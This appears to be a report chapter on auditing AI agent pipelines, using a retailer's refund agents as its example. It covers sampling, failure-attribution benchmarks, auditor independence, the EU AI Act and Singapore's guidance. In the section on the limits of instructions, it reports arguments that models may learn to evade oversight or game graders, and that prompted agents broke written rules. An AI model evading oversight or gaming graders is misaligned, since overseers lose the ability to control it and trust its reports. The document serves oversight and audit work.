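AudAgent also has to recognise personal data before it can check it. On 100 prompts from one collection, it found 75% of the personal data, and 86% of its detections were correct. On 100 samples from a harder collection, it found 52%, and 64% of its detections were correct. A report of no violations is therefore weak evidence that an agent complied, because AudAgent missed 25% to 48% of the personal data in these tests.

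The vote among models has a similar weakness. Zheng, Chen and Hu calculate that if each model is right 80% of the time, agreement by three of the four raises the confidence to 94%, but this assumes that the models make independent mistakes. A vote can also throw away a correct answer. Only DeepSeek detected that OpenAI's policy covered temporary chats, which were mentioned in a section on data retention, and a three-vote rule would drop that answer. The researchers also estimated each model's accuracy from the vote, which measures agreement with the majority rather than with the policy. They suggest sending passages on which the models disagree to a person, which would help catch details that some of the models miss but not those that all four miss.

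### How many claims to check

If a share p of all claims is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n claims contains no faults is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. For 300 claims, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, which is the limit mentioned earlier. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this limit.

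The auditor needs to check 2,995 claims (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, rounded up) to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 claims. The hours in the table assume six minutes per claim.

| Claims checked, with no faults found | Fault rate is probably below | Faulty claims this allows among 10,000 | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | 3 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 | 10 |
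| 300 | 1.0% | 99 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 | 300 |

If the auditor only cares about one month's 10,000 claims, checking about 2,600 would be enough to find at least one of ten faulty ones, because she never draws the same claim twice. Those checks would still take 260 hours, more than the refund team spends on all its reviews in a month.

The table's figures hold only if the auditor recognises every fault she sees. If she notices only 60% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 claims puts the fault rate below about 1.7%, and she would need 500 claims to bring that limit back to 1%. Even if she notices every fault, finding one in 300 claims raises the limit to about 1.6%. The sample also has to be random. If she skips claims with missing traces, she may be leaving out the ones that went wrong.

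A sample with no faults is weak evidence about any part of the system that it barely covers. Suppose the retailer changed its prompt near the end of the month and the new version handled a tenth of the claims. A random sample of 300 claims would include about 30 from the new version. If none of them had faults, the auditor could conclude only that the new version's fault rate was below 9.5%. The auditor should draw a separate sample for each version that matters.

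Sampling by risk makes more sense when the auditor has good reason to think faults are concentrated in particular areas, or when a few faults could do most of the damage. *AS 2201* tells auditors to give the most attention to the areas of highest risk, and notes that controls usually fail more often against fraud than against error. For refunds, the riskier claims might be those for large payments, amounts just under $200, or new products, and those where a supervisor overruled the agent.

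Suppose ten of the month's 10,000 claims are faulty, and eight of those are among the 400 largest refunds. Checking those 400 would uncover all eight if the auditor recognises them. A random sample of 400 would miss all ten about two-thirds of the time. But the fault rate in the risk-based sample would be 2%, while the true rate is 0.1%, so the auditor cannot use that sample to estimate the rate for all claims. A risk-based sample also finds only the problems that somebody thought to look for. A sensible plan uses both kinds of sample and reports their results separately.

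Sampling is unnecessary where code can check all 10,000 payments, for instance for a missing approval.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Once an audit finds a wrong refund, someone has to work out where the pipeline went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for doing it automatically. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, the same runs that Chen, Wang and colleagues found hard to diagnose. For each run, experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

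Three experts spent about 84 hours on the work, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their initial answers. Models were much faster, but the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right only 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step only 14.2%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

Newer results are better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had one agent turn each log into a map of which later steps had reused earlier work. A second agent followed the map backwards from the failure and checked each link against the log. The table shows their results with Claude Opus 5, which, unlike the TraceElephant agent, did not have the correct answer to the task.

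| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original methods | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, map method, automatically built systems | 125 | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, map method, hand-built system | 58 | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The 55.2% is less impressive than it looks. Runs from the automatically built systems have at most ten steps, and random guessing would find the right one 19% of the time. The previous best result was 51.6%, a difference of four or five runs. The method named the wrong step in about 70% of runs from the hand-built system, which is closer to what a company would deploy.

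The layout of a log can matter a great deal, at least for weaker models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in naming the right step rose from 21% to 48%. Claude Opus 5's rose only from 46% to 49%, perhaps because it could already work out the structure. Rerunning the system also helped a little. In TraceElephant, an agent that could restart a run from a suspected step and try a change found the right step in 33.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% when it could only read the log.

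Some of the disagreement is about what counts as the cause. Suppose the first refund agent reads $40 as $140, and a later check meant to compare the amount with the receipt lets it through. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes the first agent the cause of the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues would say the check caused it, because the refund could still be corrected until the check failed. An audit report should record both errors, since the retailer may need to improve how the agent reads receipts and repair the check.

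Experts also differ on what an agent should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 runs. They disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper argues that models have scored badly partly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. When the researchers sampled a model several times, its answers matched the range of expert views fairly well. Their criticism of the benchmarks is reasonable, although a test that accepts several answers is also easier to pass.

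The retailer can best use a model's attributions as a list of places to look. They are too unreliable to establish which team or supplier was at fault in a single case. Totals across many cases may be more reliable, because all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. Every run in Who&When and TraceElephant had failed, so neither benchmark tests whether a model can tell a bad refund from a good one.

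### Who should carry out the audit

The head of refunds chose the $200 limit, so she should explain it to the auditor but not audit it herself. *AS 2201* requires auditors to be independent. They may rely partly on other people's work, depending on how competent and objective those people are, but they can't use work by anyone who lacks either quality. The greater the risk, the more of the testing the auditors should do themselves.

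These rules cover financial reporting, but they suit agents well. An employee from another department could audit prompt changes if she understands that two runs of an agent can differ. Auditing the payment controls may justify hiring an outside firm. In either case, the auditor should choose the sample herself and get the logs directly from the system, because the team under audit could otherwise leave out cases that reflect badly on it.

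An independent auditor can do little without access to records. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure audit rights, including access to the records relevant to an incident, and arrange for independent review. If another company hosts the retailer's classifier, the contract should require that company to keep the model version, inputs and outputs for each claim and provide them on request. These terms are hard to negotiate after a failure, when the supplier may have reasons to refuse.

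A model that judges traces should meet the same two standards. Its objectivity is doubtful if it is the same model as the agent, or if the team under audit wrote its instructions. Its competence should be tested on claims for which people have already established the correct outcome. In Im's study, described earlier, the standard judge caught at most one of 11 conversations with a forbidden change. If ten of a month's 10,000 claims were bad, a judge that catches one in 11 would have about a 39% chance of missing all ten, even if it read every claim.

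A better judge can still save time by choosing which claims people read first. The auditor should then check a random sample of the claims the judge passed, since nobody else will look at those. Each problem she finds needs an owner and a deadline. After the fix, she should draw a new sample from claims handled since then, because the old sample came from the earlier version of the system.

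## What laws and official frameworks require

Some of an auditor's criteria come from outside the organisation. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on certain uses of AI, with fines for companies that breach them of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Departing from Singapore's guidance on agents does not in itself break the law. The Act and the guidance both deal mainly with what an agent does, although a few details depend on how its builders set its behaviour.

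### When a pipeline counts as high-risk

The AI Act does not define "agent". It regulates AI systems in general, and its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment, or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, managing workers, judging creditworthiness or law enforcement. The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

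Two agents with the same design can be subject to very different legal requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* contrasts an agent that screens CVs, which is high-risk, with one that summarises meeting notes, which at most has to meet transparency rules. In another of the paper's examples, a customer-service agent that processes refunds becomes high-risk only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

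The retailer's refund pipeline is therefore not high-risk as it stands. No Annex III category covers refund fraud, and the entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A new use could make the pipeline high-risk, even though the model and prompt might hardly change. It would become high-risk if the retailer used the same fraud classifier scores to decide which customers may pay in instalments, because that is a judgement about credit. It would probably also become high-risk if an agent began to rate refund supervisors on how many seeded claims they caught, since Annex III covers systems that evaluate workers' performance.

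The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Cobalt, another law firm, attributes the delay to technical standards and European Commission guidelines that are still unfinished. In early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had no guidance specific to agents, and its help desk called its answers about agents "only preliminary".

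The Omnibus postponed only part of the Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the general start date is still 2 August 2026.

### Who has to do what

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A retailer that builds its own pipeline is both. If it buys a finished pipeline, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

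Suppose the pipeline does start to decide who may pay in instalments. The table shows the main duties that would apply from December 2027.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What the retailer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Provider | Relevant, representative data that is as free of errors as possible, with checks for bias and sound labelling and cleaning | A labelling guide and provenance records |
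| 12, logging | Provider | A system that records events automatically throughout its life | Logs that the harness writes without anyone's help |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | A review screen with the evidence on it, and a stop control that works |
| 26, deployers | Deployer | Following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people with authority and support, checking the input data it controls, monitoring the system and keeping logs for at least six months | Named, trained supervisors with time to do the work |

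Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate for labels. The provider has to decide what is good enough for the purpose and be able to defend that decision. A sample labelled twice would be useful evidence. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but does not require a person to approve every decision. Its strictest rule is that two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. For other Annex III systems, *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the provider's risk assessment determines whether human review can wait until after the action.

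That leaves a lot to the provider's judgement, and the Act sets no minimum catch rate for reviewers. Article 14 names automation bias but only requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of it. The paper also reports the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she could not realistically have prevented. Article 26 offers some protection because it requires the deployer to give her authority and support.

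The duties of provider and deployer also depend on each other. Even a well-trained supervisor cannot judge a customer's application if the vendor's screen does not show it. A retailer should therefore try the review screen before it signs a contract for the system.

### The draft standard and the limits of instructions

European standards can turn these broad duties into detailed methods. Companies do not have to use them, but once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirement. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14). In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft, which the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore does not quote its clauses, but works out from the Act what any such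 standard would have to address.

The paper concludes that instructions alone cannot guarantee an agent's behaviour, and that providers need constraints outside the model. A language model may have learned to avoid oversight from its training text, which contains many examples of people and organisations doing so, or from later reinforcement learning, which may have rewarded it for getting round a human or automated grader. In either case, the model might evade oversight even when its prompt forbids this.

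It applies the same reasoning to security. An agent that summarises email, for example, should have read-only access, whatever its prompt contains.

This is the paper's interpretation, but it fits the experiments described earlier, in many of which prompted agents broke written rules. The Act does not forbid prompted controls. A provider could try to show that testing and human review make up for their weakness, but this would be hard to show for an important control.

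The paper also argues that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways the provider cannot trace. In April 2026 it described those requirements as already binding. After the Omnibus, providers of Annex III systems have until December 2027 to comply, but they will need the same evidence then.

### When a change turns a deployer into a provider

A retailer that built its own system is already its provider. For one that bought the system, Article 25 describes three ways to become the provider:

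- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- making a substantial modification to a high-risk system
- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The definition does not mention model weights, so the same criteria apply to fine-tuning and prompt edits.

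Suppose the retailer buys a credit agent and fine-tunes it on its own past decisions. If the vendor never planned for this and the agent becomes less accurate for some groups of customers, the retailer has probably become the provider. If the vendor assessed such fine-tuning in advance and the retailer stays within the vendor's limits, it probably has not.

A retailer that changes a purchased refund agent's prompt only to make its messages friendlier should not become the provider. But adding one line that tells the agent to approve or refuse instalment plans would give it a high-risk purpose and make the retailer the provider, even without changing the model. Deleting the instruction to send borderline credit applications to a person could also have this effect, if human oversight depended on it. So could changing a rule in a policy engine, unless the vendor meant customers to adjust that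 rule.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* also considers changes that nobody makes deliberately. Choosing among documented tools, looking up documents and adapting within one session are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw and tested them. Further training on live data may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it. The hardest case is an agent whose saved notes gradually change its behaviour, because EU product law developed around separate events such as software updates. The paper recommends regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, with a fresh assessment if its behaviour moves past a set limit.

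Companies can confuse this with the threshold for becoming the provider of a general-purpose *model*. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, a company crosses that threshold if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the retailer fine-tunes it on 10,000 claims of 500 tokens each, going through them three times. The retailer processes 15 million tokens and, since the computing power per token is roughly the same, uses about a millionth of the original amount. It would not become the provider of the model, but it could still become the provider of a high-risk system because of one line in a prompt.

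### Singapore's guidance on agents

Of the official texts covered here, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals most directly with agents. IMDA updated it in May and June 2026. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, and when an agent behaves unusually. Organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for them, even if another company supplied them.

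The framework prefers access controls that make a tool unavailable, rather than prompts that tell an agent not to use it. Where a limit is less reliable, it recommends more monitoring or human review. A retailer whose $200 limit exists only in a prompt, for example, would need to watch payments more closely than one that enforces the limit in code. Of the published frameworks considered here, this one comes closest to making oversight depend on how builders constrain an agent.

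But the advice applies to each limit, not to the agent as a whole. The framework's risk factors mainly concern the agent's work and access, such as the tolerance for error, how sensitive the data is, whether actions can be reversed and how much the agent decides for itself. An agent with enforced rules could still score badly on all of them.

In one of its case studies, Dayos, an enterprise software company, applied these factors by scoring each type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer approves the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study shows that the scheme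 is workable and reports savings on software licences, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the scheme is safe.

IMDA also gives an example close to the refund pipeline. A customer-support agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. As a result, the company can promise a customer a refund and then refuse it. A retailer with both agents needs a written rule about which one prevails, and should not let the support agent promise a refund before the revenue-protection agent has checked it.

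### Rules for Singapore's banks

If a bank in Singapore owned the refund pipeline, the bank would also have to consider guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, issued on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Institutions should meet the sections on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and those on controls and capability by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

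Breaching a guideline from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is not an offence, but it can affect how MAS rates an institution's risk, so a bank has good reason to comply.

The bank would need an inventory of its AI systems that records their approved uses, their training data and the people accountable for them. It would then assess each system by its autonomy and the consequences of poor performance. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that basic policies are enough for low-impact uses such as proofreading emails. Credit decisions need stricter controls. A bank that cannot bring a supplier's AI within its accepted level of risk should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need.

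In July 2026, MAS published a separate, more specific white paper with banks and technology firms, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It proposes checkpoints that, much like a policy engine, verify and record each intended action before it runs. Firms have tried it in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), which gives no results from those trials. Fintech News Singapore describes SAFR as a "potential approach", and a bank can meet the guidelines in other ways.

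### Audits that deployers must carry out

The AI Act does not generally require deployers to hire an outside auditor. Even providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. A deployer that uses an AI system to judge people's creditworthiness must assess the system's effect on their fundamental rights before first using it, but the deployer also does this assessment itself.

Some sectors and places have firmer audit duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. Most of these firms must conduct regular internal audits of how they manage technology risks, and their contracts for critical services must let them audit the supplier. In New York City, Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past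 year. Neither law covers an ordinary retailer's refund pipeline, however it was built.

### The refund pipeline under these rules

The table assumes that the retailer built its pipeline, serves customers in the EU and Singapore, and uses the pipeline only for refunds.

| Text | Status | Does it apply? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transparency duties | Binding | Yes, if an agent communicates with customers | The retailer, mainly as provider |
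| EU data protection law | Binding | Yes, because claims contain personal data | The retailer, which decides why and how to use the data |
| AI Act, Articles 10, 12, 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 for Annex III uses | No, unless the pipeline takes on a high-risk use | The retailer, as both provider and deployer |
| IMDA framework | Guidance | Yes, as good practice | The retailer |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations | No, because the retailer is not a financial institution | — |
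| SAFR | Industry proposal | No, though the retailer could borrow the idea | — |

The transparency duties require that customers know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text or images must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

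Data protection law may matter more to a customer whose claim the pipeline rejects. It restricts decisions made without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and refusing money that a customer is legally owed could qualify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites February 2026 guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, which confirms that the organisation deploying an agent, here the retailer, remains legally responsible even when the agent acts autonomously.

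These duties apply whether the agent uses a prompt, fine-tuning or enforced rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to begin by listing the agent's external actions, data, connected systems and affected people, not by classifying its architecture.

Article 10 is a partial exception. It applies in full to systems whose development involves training a model on data, but for other systems it covers only the test data. If the pipeline became high-risk, a retailer that had fine-tuned its classifier would have to account for its own training examples. It is less clear how far a retailer that had only written a prompt for another company's model would have to answer for training data it had never seen. The model's developer must separately give technical documentation to companies that build on the model.

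A policy engine that only applies rules written by people is probably not an AI system under the Act, but the agent whose actions it checks still is. Adding an engine therefore does not take the pipeline outside the Act. The engine could give the retailer better evidence that a limit worked, as long as the logs also show that no payment bypassed the engine.
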